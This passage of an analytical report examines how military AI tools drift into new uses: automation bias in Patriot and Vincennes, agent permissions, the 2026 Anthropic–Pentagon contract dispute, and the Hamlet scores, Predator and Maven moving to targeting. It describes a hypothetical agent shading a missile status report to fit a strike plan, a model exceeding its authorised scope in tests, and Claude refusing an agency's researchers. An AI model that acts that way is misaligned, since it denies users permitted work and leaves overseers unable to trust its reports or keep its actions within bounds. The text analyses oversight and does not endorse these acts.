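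The Board recommended more operator oversight and control, and the Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications. But when Hawley wrote in 2017, training was still too short, and crews still did not stay in their jobs long enough to become proficient. Similar errors recurred in tests when events did not follow the script. Patriot crews had very little time and controlled the weapon directly, so their experience is a poor guide to how mechanics who can open a missile behave, but a better guide to how planners or warning officers might behave in a crisis.

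### Distrust of sound advice

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, forbade them to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this impractical because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask. Yet Patriot had performed well in missile defence. The Defense Science Board judged eight of its nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. No more ballistic missiles came during that war, so the restriction did no harm.

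In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues say the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this output and trusted their own mistaken judgement. Petrov was right to overrule a machine, but a general instruction to be sceptical would have supported the Vincennes crew's decision as well as his.

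The figures from the West Point experiment probably overstate how often people distrust AI advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of the trials counted, and the public in 45.1%, which makes distrust appear far more common than automation bias. But the count seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer, so there was nothing to change. If 236 cadets each completed five easy rounds and received AI advice in 44% of them, there would be about 519 trials with advice, close to the 516 counted. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may also keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the AI.

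Even a small amount of misplaced distrust can do harm when a machine is accurate. If the improved forecasting tool makes 100 errors in 10,000 forecasts, 9,900 forecasts are correct. Reviewers who caught every error but wrongly rejected 2% of the correct forecasts would introduce 198 new errors. The squadron would have fewer errors if it accepted every forecast. But the number of errors is not enough to settle the choice, because their consequences differ. Wrongly rejecting a fault forecast could leave a faulty missile in a strike plan, while wrongly accepting one could remove a sound missile.

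Hawley advises crews to build trust gradually, through experience, and separately for each kind of situation. Mechanics can do this if they keep opening missiles and recording which forecasts were right. Strike planners who receive only the availability flag get no such feedback, so they cannot learn when to trust the forecast behind it.

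## How software and contracts let a tool take on new tasks

A squadron that trusts its forecasting software will soon want it to do more. The kind of software the Air Force has bought determines how much work adding tasks takes, and the contract largely determines whether anyone has to ask permission.

### Narrow and general-purpose models

The fault forecaster in the invented missile wing is a narrow model, trained only to estimate whether a guidance unit will fail. If the wing also wanted forecasts for rocket motors, engineers would have to collect motor readings, match them with past failures, and train and test a new model. That could take a year and would need funding, which would give a reviewer a chance to ask what the forecasts are for. Without that work, planners can only put the model's existing output to new uses, as they did with the availability flags.

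A general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, can do many different jobs. Its developers train it on an enormous range of text, and users tell it what to do in ordinary words. A mechanic can ask it to summarise a missile's repair history, and a staff officer can ask the same model which missiles the wing can count on next month. Adding the officer's task takes one new sentence and perhaps a connection to another database.

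A language model will also produce answers for tasks it does badly. If asked about rocket motors, it will usually write a fluent paragraph whether or not it has good data, and the reader may be unable to tell the difference. Nobody will rely on the guidance forecaster for motors, because it makes no predictions about them.

Military testing could miss a change of this kind. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a dispute between the Pentagon and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes the tests run before each new Claude model is deployed. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers give the model prompts that mimic real applications. Once deployed, the model stays the same until a new one replaces it.

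A new model therefore leads to a test, but headquarters could put the old model to a new use, such as answering questions about availability, without anyone testing it for that use. The Pentagon may have other checks on new uses that do not appear in the ruling because they were not relevant to it.

### What an agent can read and write

Unlike a model that only answers questions, an AI agent can pass its answers on without relying on people. According to the California district court, Claude can carry out tasks without continuing direction when it has access to tools, and the risk that a model departs from its developers' goals is greater when it works with little or no supervision. An agent's permissions determine which records and programs it can open and whether it can change them.

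Suppose the missile wing gives an agent four permissions over two years, each to save somebody work.

| Permission | Why the wing grants it | What a mistake could do | Launch-relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read maintenance records | Engineers want quick answers about parts | Mislead an engineer, who can check the original record | No |
| Write work orders | Schedulers are tired of retyping the agent's findings | Send mechanics to open a sound missile | Only if an open order changes the availability flag |
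| Draft status reports | The daily report takes an officer two hours | Make headquarters count a sound missile as unavailable | Yes |
| Query planning systems | Schedulers want to repair the most needed missiles first | Let the needs of the plan colour the status report | Yes, in combination with drafting reports |

The agent becomes relevant to launch decisions when it starts drafting status reports, because planners use those reports to allocate weapons. An officer still signs each report, but checking the draft properly would mean repeating the two hours of work the agent was supposed to save.

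An agent that can only read a plan cannot alter it, but read access becomes a risk when the same agent also writes the status report. Suppose the agent reads that a strike option needs ten missiles from this wing, while its draft report lists nine as available. If it has been instructed to resolve inconsistencies between records, it might reconsider the tenth missile, whose forecast is doubtful, and list it as available. Every action would be within its permissions. A human clerk could do the same, but would probably understand that the entry should describe the missile's condition, not what the plan needs.

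A reviewer who looked only at the planning request would see read-only access and might approve it quickly. The agent the Air Force wants for the Minuteman III would need only the first permission for the work described so far.

The wing could also grant broad permissions and instruct the agent not to use some of them, but this is a much weaker boundary. An instruction works only if the model follows it, while an account without write access to the status record cannot change it whatever the model does. AI agents acted outside their authorised scope in 2026. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI held back a new model partly because it had exceeded its authorised scope in internal tests.

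### How small changes escape review

If someone had proposed an agent with all four permissions at the start, the Air Force might well have refused. It could still end up with one, because each request for a new permission is a small step from what the agent already does.

Suppose the Air Force requires a safety review for any change that would raise the risk of a wrong entry in the status record by 10% or more. Over three years, engineers make ten changes, such as adding a data source or shortening a confirmation screen. Each raises the risk by 8%, so none of them needs a review. Together they have this effect:

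*1.08¹⁰ ≈ 2.16*

The risk has more than doubled, so if the system began with 10 wrong entries a year, it now produces about 22. A change-control rule that compared each version with the one reviewers originally approved would have caught the second change, since two 8% increases compound to almost 17%.

Real changes are less regular. Some reduce risk, and engineers can rarely measure the effect of a software change on a nuclear system to within a few percent. More often they label a change "minor" or "major", which makes the total effect harder to see because labels can't be multiplied together. Different offices may also make the changes. For example, a contractor updates the software, a communications unit connects a database and the squadron rewrites the agent's instructions, but none of them has a list of what the others have done.

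A single large change can also take a function beyond what its safety assessment covered, as happened with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX. MCAS could push the airliner's nose down without a command from the pilots. An earlier version on Boeing's KC-46 military tanker compared readings from two sensors, but the 737 MAX version relied on one. Boeing first meant the 737 MAX version for unusual high-speed manoeuvres and limited each movement of the tail's stabiliser to 0.6 degrees. After flight tests, the company extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees, without a full new safety assessment. In 2018 and 2019, bad sensor data repeatedly triggered MCAS on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

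MCAS shows how people can keep relying on an old assessment after the function it covered has changed. It is a weaker example of slow accumulation, because the fourfold increase would have crossed any sensible threshold. A nuclear force could make the same mistake if it borrowed a well-tested maintenance agent from a transport fleet and relied on the assessment done there.

### Platform contracts and pressure for speed

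A contract can force a review of a new use even if the software does not. If the Air Force's contract says a tool is for forecasting faults, a headquarters that wants to use it for something else may need an amendment. Lawyers and budget staff would then see the new use in writing.

Platform contracts remove much of that friction. Through them, the military buys access to a system that many offices can use for many purposes, as it now does with Maven. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to integrate AI across the department. Defence contractors also build Claude into their own products, so an office can acquire a general-purpose model in a product it bought for a narrower purpose. Buying this way keeps the military from paying several times for the same thing, and one security review can serve many users. But the review covers the platform,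 and reviewers cannot know how each office will later use it.

Commanders are also under pressure to put AI into service quickly. GovCIO Media & Research's *Air Force Pushes ‘AI-First’ Strategy* describes an April 2026 plan that shifts the Air Force's data and AI board from managing risk to "aggressive barrier removal". Testers are to gather enough evidence for a quick decision to field a tool instead of completing an exhaustive checklist. The Air Force also wants to move models built on less classified networks to more classified ones. Its secretary, Troy Meink, lists predictive maintenance among the intended benefits.

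Under such a plan, a tester has probably done enough by showing that an agent answers maintenance questions well. Asking what might happen if planners used those answers would look like the checklist testing that the strategy tells testers to avoid. The missile force may move more slowly than the rest of the Air Force, because nuclear weapons have their own safety requirements and a spokesperson said the service would balance fast fielding with "statutory rigor". Even so, the strategy makes it harder for a cautious reviewer to justify a delay.

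Contract terms have changed in the same direction. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a clause permitting "any lawful use". Such a clause determines which uses a supplier can object to, but it does not mean that anyone in the military has assessed the uses it permits. A use could be lawful and still be a bad idea in a nuclear system, such as letting strike planners read a maintenance forecast.

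### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic refused to accept this clause in full, which led to the best-documented dispute so far over limits in military AI contracts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's policy for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon wanted all the restrictions removed. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

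Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons the following February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that the law on surveillance had fallen behind the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence but said today's models were too unreliable to run them. He accepted that the Pentagon, not a company, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

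The Pentagon's main document is a four-page memo dated 2 March, which the California district court quotes at length. In it, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He objected to terms that constrained the Pentagon beyond what the law required, and said the company wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits.

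Both sides said they did not want the two disputed uses, which were mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. They disagreed about who would decide what counted as either one. The radio station WFMD quoted a Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that the department had no interest in these uses and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal.

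On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a designation that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear warheads, told its teams to pause any agency-funded work that used Anthropic's AI. The instruction suggests that a general-purpose model was already in use in the nuclear weapons complex, though possibly for work as ordinary as drafting documents.

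Removing Claude from the Pentagon's systems took months. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the transfer of classified work was still under way, more than six months after the president's order. A nuclear force that found a tool doing something it should not might also need months to replace it, and would have to decide whether to keep using it in the meantime.

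### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. On 27 August 2026 the California district court ruled for the company on most of its claims. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. It also found that the first law concerned sabotage by an adversary, and that Anthropic was not an adversary. Government lawyers had by then backed away from the claim that the company could access deployed models. The judge also noted that two days after writing his memo, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

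The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the court was interpreting the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers risks from "any person", not just adversaries. The majority held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company never touched the model again. It also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy.

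The courts gave different weight to much the same evidence. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, the appeals court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The California court had discussed what appears to be the same episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The episode is therefore weak evidence about the military version, but it does show that safeguards meant for one group of users can get in the way of another, and a military buyer could reasonably worry about that.

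Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported on 18 November that the government had opposed the request. Two days later the court had still not decided, and *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would grant a rehearing. For now the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts, while the California court's injunction still blocks the designation made under the other law.

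### Flexible terms or limits

The military's case for flexible terms begins with democratic control, because voters can remove a president but not a technology company's executives. MeriTalk quoted acting attorney general Todd Blanche, who wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". There is also a practical argument about reliability. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the conservative think tank America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

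That objection is strongest in nuclear operations. A commander with ten minutes to assess a warning cannot call a supplier to ask for an exception, and software that refused a task at that moment would be a serious failure. A buyer also cannot list in advance every use a general-purpose model might have. If each use had to be negotiated, staff would wait months for permission to do harmless things.

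Developers reply that they know best where their models fail. Amodei told Michael in January 2026 that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of what its models can do and how they fail, and were not meant to second-guess the Pentagon's conduct of operations. A group of 17 former national security officials argued in a court filing, covered in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, that developers will avoid adopting safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get them blacklisted.

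Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its defence contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions". If that is accurate, the Pentagon has accepted some limits in a supplier's contracts, but their effect depends heavily on who interprets them.

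Both sides probably overstated what Anthropic's two limits could do. The company had no technical way to enforce them and could not see what military users typed. The version of Claude built for national security customers scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. The limits therefore gave Anthropic little of the veto that Hegseth feared, and gave the public little protection unless officials chose to respect them.

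None of these terms would have limited the hypothetical missile agent to maintenance work. Reading repair records, drafting status reports and querying plans involve no surveillance of Americans, and a human still decides whether to launch. Amodei's statement lists operational planning among Claude's existing military uses. OpenAI's ban on automated decisions might not apply either, since the company describes its role as helping to inform such decisions. A more useful term would name the people who may rely on a tool's output and require military reviewers to approve any new group of users. The supplier would have no veto, and strike planners could not become users simply by asking the agent a question.

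## Three military systems that moved from observation to targeting

The US military has several times used systems built for observation to help choose targets. Three well-known cases are the Hamlet Evaluation System in Vietnam, the Predator drone and Project Maven. There is no public record of a maintenance tool changing a nuclear strike plan. This section compares the three cases by what the original limit was, what changed, who approved the change, what review took place, and what followed.

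### Scoring hamlets in Vietnam

In 1967 the United States and South Vietnam began grading the security of hamlets, the small settlements that made up South Vietnamese villages. American district advisers gave each hamlet a letter from A to E, based on their own impressions. Two studies in 1968 found that the grades did not always match actual conditions, so the US government hired a defence consulting firm to devise a more objective measure. From July 1969, advisers and South Vietnamese officials answered 169 questions about each hamlet, monthly or quarterly, and a computer turned the answers into a score.

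Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, reconstructed the calculation from old computer tapes and uncatalogued papers. The program sorted most of the questions into 19 groups and scored each group in four steps:

1. It started by assuming that the hamlet was equally likely to belong to any of five classes, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure).
2. After each answer it updated those chances with Bayes' rule, using a table of how likely hamlets in each class were to give that answer.
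3. It gave five points to A, four to B and so on down to one for E, and averaged the points, weighted by the chance of each class.
4. It rounded the average to the nearest whole number.

The program then combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, into one overall score. When it combined two, it took their average and rounded down.

In an invented example, a group contains a single question, whether insurgents attacked the hamlet this month, and the answer is no.

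| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a hamlet in this class reports no attack | 95% | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Chance that this hamlet belongs to the class, given the answer | 28% | 27% | 21% | 15% | 9% |

The weighted average is 3.51, which rounds to 4. If the designers had set the last figure in the first row at 33% instead of 30%, the average would have been 3.49 and the hamlet would have scored 3. The real figures were uncertain by at least that much. For one of the groups, the designers surveyed field officers, whose estimates varied widely, then dropped the most extreme answers and averaged the rest.

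Rounding could also change the overall score. In one of Dell and Querubin's examples, a hamlet's group scores of 4.7 and 4.49 round to 5 and 4, which combine into an overall score of 4. Had the second score been 4.50, both would have rounded to 5 and the hamlet would have counted as very secure. The computer did not save or print the unrounded scores, so Air Force planners saw only whole numbers, as Dell and Querubin explain in a summary of their work.

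### How the scores entered bombing plans

The original limit on how the scores could be used was loose. Officials wanted them to track the progress of the war, but Robert McNamara, the defence secretary until 1968, had set up several data systems of this kind to help allocate resources. Declassified Air Force histories list hamlet security, enemy movements and the safety of friendly troops among the factors that planners weighed when allocating bombing missions each week.

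Much of the record on targeting is still classified, so it is unclear who first decided to use the scores in this way or whether anyone reviewed the decision. One existing check had weakened by then. Before 1968, planners had to answer a detailed set of questions to allocate a flight, but the military streamlined this process as the air war grew. Over half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to real-time intelligence, so an existing rating could have more influence on them.

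It is hard to measure what bombing does to an insurgency, because commanders tend to bomb places where insurgents are already gaining ground. Dell and Querubin avoided this problem by comparing hamlets just below a rounding threshold with hamlets just above it. The two groups had been similar before the scoring, but planners were significantly more likely to bomb those just below. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

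*effect of bombing = difference in outcome at the threshold ÷ difference in bombing at the threshold*

Suppose bombing was 20 percentage points more common just below the threshold, and insurgent squads were later 6 points more common there. Bombing would then have raised the chance of a squad by 6 ÷ 20 = 0.30, or 30 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if the scores affected hamlets through bombing alone. Dell and Querubin found no evidence that commanders systematically used the scores to direct ground troops or ships.

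The table gives their estimates of what happened when a hamlet went from no bombing to the average amount.

| Outcome | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The village had an insurgent guerrilla squad | +27 |
| The insurgents' political branch was active | +25 |
| Insurgents attacked local forces, officials or civilians | +9 |
| The local government collected taxes | −25 |
| Residents had access to a primary school | −16 |
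| Residents took part in non-communist civic groups | −13 |

The bombing was therefore counterproductive. Security worsened in hamlets that aircraft had bombed, which lowered the next quarter's score and made further bombing likely. A planner who looked only at the falling score could easily have concluded that the hamlet needed more bombing. The KGB's search for signs of war was self-reinforcing in a similar way, but for Vietnam there are statistical estimates of the damage.

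During a 1969 pilot, the computer calculated scores but officials did not distribute them, and Dell and Querubin found no effects at the thresholds. The scores began to influence bombing only after planners received them.

The estimates apply to hamlets that planners would bomb or spare depending on the score, not to important targets that they would have bombed anyway because they had detailed intelligence. Some of the outcome data came from the same advisers who answered the questionnaires, and one former adviser wrote that the work was hasty and the answers inflated. However, military records and opinion surveys showed similar patterns. Commanders also had a quota of flights, so the scores may have changed which hamlets were bombed without increasing the total amount of bombing.

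### The Predator: from cameras to missiles

The Predator drone was at first physically limited to observation, because it carried cameras and no weapons. The US military began using it in 1995 to watch the Balkans. In the Kosovo war of 1999, its crews could see a target but had to describe it over the radio to the pilot of an armed aircraft, who often struggled to find it. General John Jumper, who then commanded US air forces in Europe, asked for a laser designator, a device that marks a target so that another aircraft's bombs can home in on it. Engineers fitted one within weeks, but by then the war was almost over. Jumper later said that the Air Force then removed the designators because the approved programme did not include them.

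In 2000 Jumper took charge of the command that prepares the Air Force's combat aircraft. He had the designators restored and pushed to arm the drone with Hellfires, laser-guided missiles built to destroy tanks. Government lawyers first had to decide whether a drone with a missile counted as a ground-launched cruise missile, which a 1987 nuclear arms treaty with the Soviet Union had banned. They concluded it did not, and in February 2001 the Air Force fired a Hellfire from a Predator in flight.

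The CIA flew unarmed Predators over Afghanistan in 2000 to look for Osama bin Laden, and some officials believed one had filmed him. The agency's director, George Tenet, was still wary of an armed version. The 9/11 Commission reported that a week before the attacks of 11 September 2001, he asked who would be in the chain of command, who would fire, and whether American leaders were comfortable with the CIA acting outside the military.

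After the attacks this hesitation ended, and armed Predators were flying over Afghanistan by October. In November 2002 the CIA used one in Yemen to kill a man suspected of involvement in the bombing of an American warship, along with others in his car. That year the Air Force changed the aircraft's designation from RQ-1 to MQ-1, where R stands for reconnaissance and M for multi-role.

Senior officials therefore debated the expansion before choosing it, although they kept much of the debate secret. They could hardly avoid the question, because arming a drone meant buying, fitting and testing a missile. The later growth of targeted killing needed no such change to the aircraft, because officials could add people to a target list without giving engineers anything new to test. Dell and Querubin cite data suggesting that civilians made up 25% of the people killed in US drone strikes in Pakistan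 after 2004.

### Project Maven and the assurances of 2018

The Predator and other drones produced far more video than people could watch. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to apply AI to the problem. Its first task was to detect and label objects such as vehicles and people in drone video, so analysts would know where to look.

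Cameron Stanley, who later led the project and now heads the Pentagon's AI office, described this early aim in a demonstration covered by DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). He said that people who stare at a screen for 16 hours a day get tired and miss things, so the software would direct them to what mattered.

Google supplied image-recognition technology for the project, and in 2018 thousands of its employees protested. The company said the software flagged images for people to review and was only for non-offensive uses. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. Employees replied in an open letter that this ruled out only a few direct uses, and that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it to help with those tasks. Google withdrew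 that year, and Palantir, a data analysis company, soon became the project's main industrial partner.

The employees were right that the assurance was weak. It described Google's software under Google's contract and did not bind the Pentagon or the next supplier. Read literally, it might even fit what Maven does today, because a person still orders each strike and the assurance did not address helping that person choose the target.

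Labelling video was plausibly just the first job in a plan for Maven that always included more, which makes the project a weaker case of function creep inside the Pentagon. Its formal name, the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, suggests a broader purpose than sorting video, and CSIS describes that purpose as bringing AI to warfighters. But Google's employees and the public had heard only about the labelling, so they had no chance to object to the rest.

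### From labelled video to strike orders

The Maven Smart System, the software platform that grew out of the project, combines many kinds of data on one map. The version used by Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources in 2024. In the workflow CSIS describes, image-recognition models mark possible targets with a yellow box. The user selects one, and the software proposes aircraft or other weapons that could strike it and ranks them by distance, fuel and time. The user can then order the strike and watch the result without leaving the program.

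Maven grew through the stages of automation described earlier. The 2017 software gathered and analysed information. The platform also helps select a decision and provides the means to carry it out, although a person has to approve each step. Stanley said staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. This was slow, but each transfer gave somebody a chance to notice a mistake.

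Its use in combat became public in February 2024, when Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg News that image-recognition software had helped to identify targets for more than 85 US air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. She said that people checked every result, and that software the command had tried for recommending weapons and an order of attack often did worse than human planners. Recommending weapons is now a standard part of the platform, but Stanley's demonstration did not show how much this feature has improved.

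The contract's value and the number of users grew quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that Palantir won a five-year, $480 million contract in May 2024 to give thousands of people at five military commands access to the platform. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. The platform reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes the Pentagon official James Mazol, who put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September.

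Contract ceilings overstate what the military has committed to spend. In 2026 the Pentagon told its staff to move the Maven contracts to an Army agreement with Palantir that has a $10 billion ceiling. The Army calls that figure a maximum, not a commitment, according to Observer's *Alex Karp, Palmer Luckey and the Pentagon’s New Defense-Tech Order* (2026). The agreement replaced 75 separate contracts, an example of the platform buying described earlier.

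In exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven could match an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting without sacrificing rigour, because people still validate the labels.

A rough calculation casts some doubt on this. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, said that analysts once spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If that had been true of the 2,000 people in Iraq, they would have done as much analysis as 60 people working on it full-time. Even if Maven did all the gathering, a cell of 20 would have only a third as much time to think about the same number of targets. Cukor was not describing that cell and his percentages were loose, so the calculation is only a reason to ask how long people look at each target, for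 which there are no public figures.

The platform has since used language models, including Claude, the model at the centre of the contract dispute described earlier, to answer questions about battlefield data and suggest next steps. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that such models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Together, those gains would make targeting fifty times faster, but the official did not explain how they were measured.

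### Formal status in 2026

On 9 March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record by the end of September. That would give it its own line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan. His memo said the change would ensure rigorous testing and clear accountability. But the military had already been using Maven in combat for at least two years, and the war with Iran was in its second week.

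The memo contained almost two dozen instructions. Feinberg allowed the office in charge of the transition to adjust its deadlines if a task would hurt Maven's delivery to troops. It is unclear whether the Pentagon completed the transition on time.

Emelia Probasco, a Georgetown University researcher and former Navy officer, told DefenseScoop that Maven grew so fast because it had very little structure, and that it would not have grown as much if it had become a program of record earlier (*Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, 2026). She saw the lack of structure as an advantage and worried that program-of-record status might stifle innovation. But the formal requirements that might have slowed Maven down would also have given reviewers a chance to examine its new uses.

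A former senior defence official quoted in the same article distinguished software that shows people the situation from software that commanders use to run operations. The official called them "two fundamentally different things" and wanted to see which Maven would become. In Stanley's demonstration, a user finds a target and acts on it in one program, which suggests that Maven had already begun to move from the first kind to the second. Feinberg's memo also suggests this, because it placed the platform within a wider plan to connect US sensors, weapons and decision-makers.

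### Maven in the Iran campaign

The US air campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*). That is about one every 86 seconds. Officials claimed they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Stanley gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

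CSIS calls the first day's total ten times what was possible before the platform existed. But these figures measure the whole campaign, and Maven's share is hard to separate because the number of strikes also depends on aircraft, missiles and bases. Caine said some of the attacks hit hundreds of preplanned targets, which staff could have prepared over months. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment when reporters asked how well Maven had performed, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Stanley has an interest in crediting the platform because his office runs it and he used to lead the project.

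Accounts of Maven's role also differ. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes a Washington Post report that Maven and Claude suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The former defence official who spoke to DefenseScoop said that people who saw Stanley's demonstration wrongly concluded that AI was running the war. Both accounts can be right, because if software draws up and ranks the list, commanders can make every decision and still consider few targets that the software left out.

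On the first day, a strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed more than 170 people, most of them students. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times report that an ongoing US investigation had found the United States responsible. Media reports say the building had once been part of a military complex. An outdated record could explain such a mistake, but the published accounts do not establish that one did, or that Maven had any part in choosing the school. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* reports experts' concern that human review of AI-selected targets is becoming a rubber stamp. To test this for any one strike, investigators would need to know what the software displayed and how long someone examined it.

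### From targeting back to logistics

Since the campaign, Maven has also spread in the opposite direction, from targeting to administration. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. A licence that began in October 2026 lets every Marine Corps command use it, and Marines now file situation reports through a Maven application instead of by hand. Stanley said in September that his next task was to connect supply data back to procurement.

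If one platform held both readiness data and targeting tools, maintenance data could reach strike planners through a single query. The Pentagon has good reason to want this link, because a campaign of 13,000 strikes uses up munitions and spare parts.

No public evidence shows that Maven does this for nuclear forces. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that the military uses the platform in every combatant command. That would include Strategic Command, but the article also describes the commands as regional theatres, which Strategic Command is not. When DefenseScoop asked the commands about Maven, Strategic Command referred the questions to the Pentagon, which declined to comment. If Strategic Command uses Maven, it could be for its conventional work.

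The office that runs Maven has also become harder to follow. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office, though Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* says its programmes will continue unchanged. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts want the office to publish more information, as it did under its old name.

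### Open decisions and unreviewed changes

| Question | Hamlet Evaluation System | Predator | Project Maven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original limit | Measure the security of hamlets | Carry cameras but no weapons | Label objects in drone video |
| What changed | Air planners used the scores to allocate bombing | The Air Force added a laser, then missiles | The software began to rank weapons and carry strike orders |
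| Who approved it | Unclear | Senior Air Force officers and, for the CIA's use, the White House | Several Pentagon offices, then the deputy defence secretary |
| What review took place | None is publicly known | Lawyers examined an arms treaty, and officials debated who could fire | Exercises and contract decisions, with formal testing promised in 2026 |
| What followed | More insurgent activity in the hamlets bombed | Targeted killing in several countries | Use in a campaign against 13,000 targets, and over 100,000 users |

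The Predator is the clearest case of open expansion. Officials knew they were turning a surveillance aircraft into a weapon, asked whether they were allowed to, and decided to go ahead. The drone went from finding targets to striking them, and each step required new equipment that anyone inspecting the aircraft could see.

The hamlet scores are the most likely case of function creep, although evidence of a classified approval could change that judgement. The computer program and its output stayed the same, but air planners began reading the output. Rounding hid the uncertainty in each score, much as an availability flag would hide the uncertainty in a fault forecast. Planners also had fewer questions to answer before each flight, so they had fewer occasions to ask whether the score should influence the bombing.

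Maven falls between them. Leaders openly approved the money, contracts and new users, and Feinberg's memo openly endorsed AI in military decisions. But no published review has assessed the whole change from labelling video to helping choose targets and weapons. Unless the Pentagon carried one out in secret, the change would count as function creep by Naarttijärvi's test, despite the open approvals. The change also resembles the growing list of permissions that the missile wing gave its agent.

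Maven also grew through platform contracts and wartime demand for speed. It is less clear whether its users rely on it too much, because no investigation of Maven comparable to those of the Patriot shootdowns has been made public.

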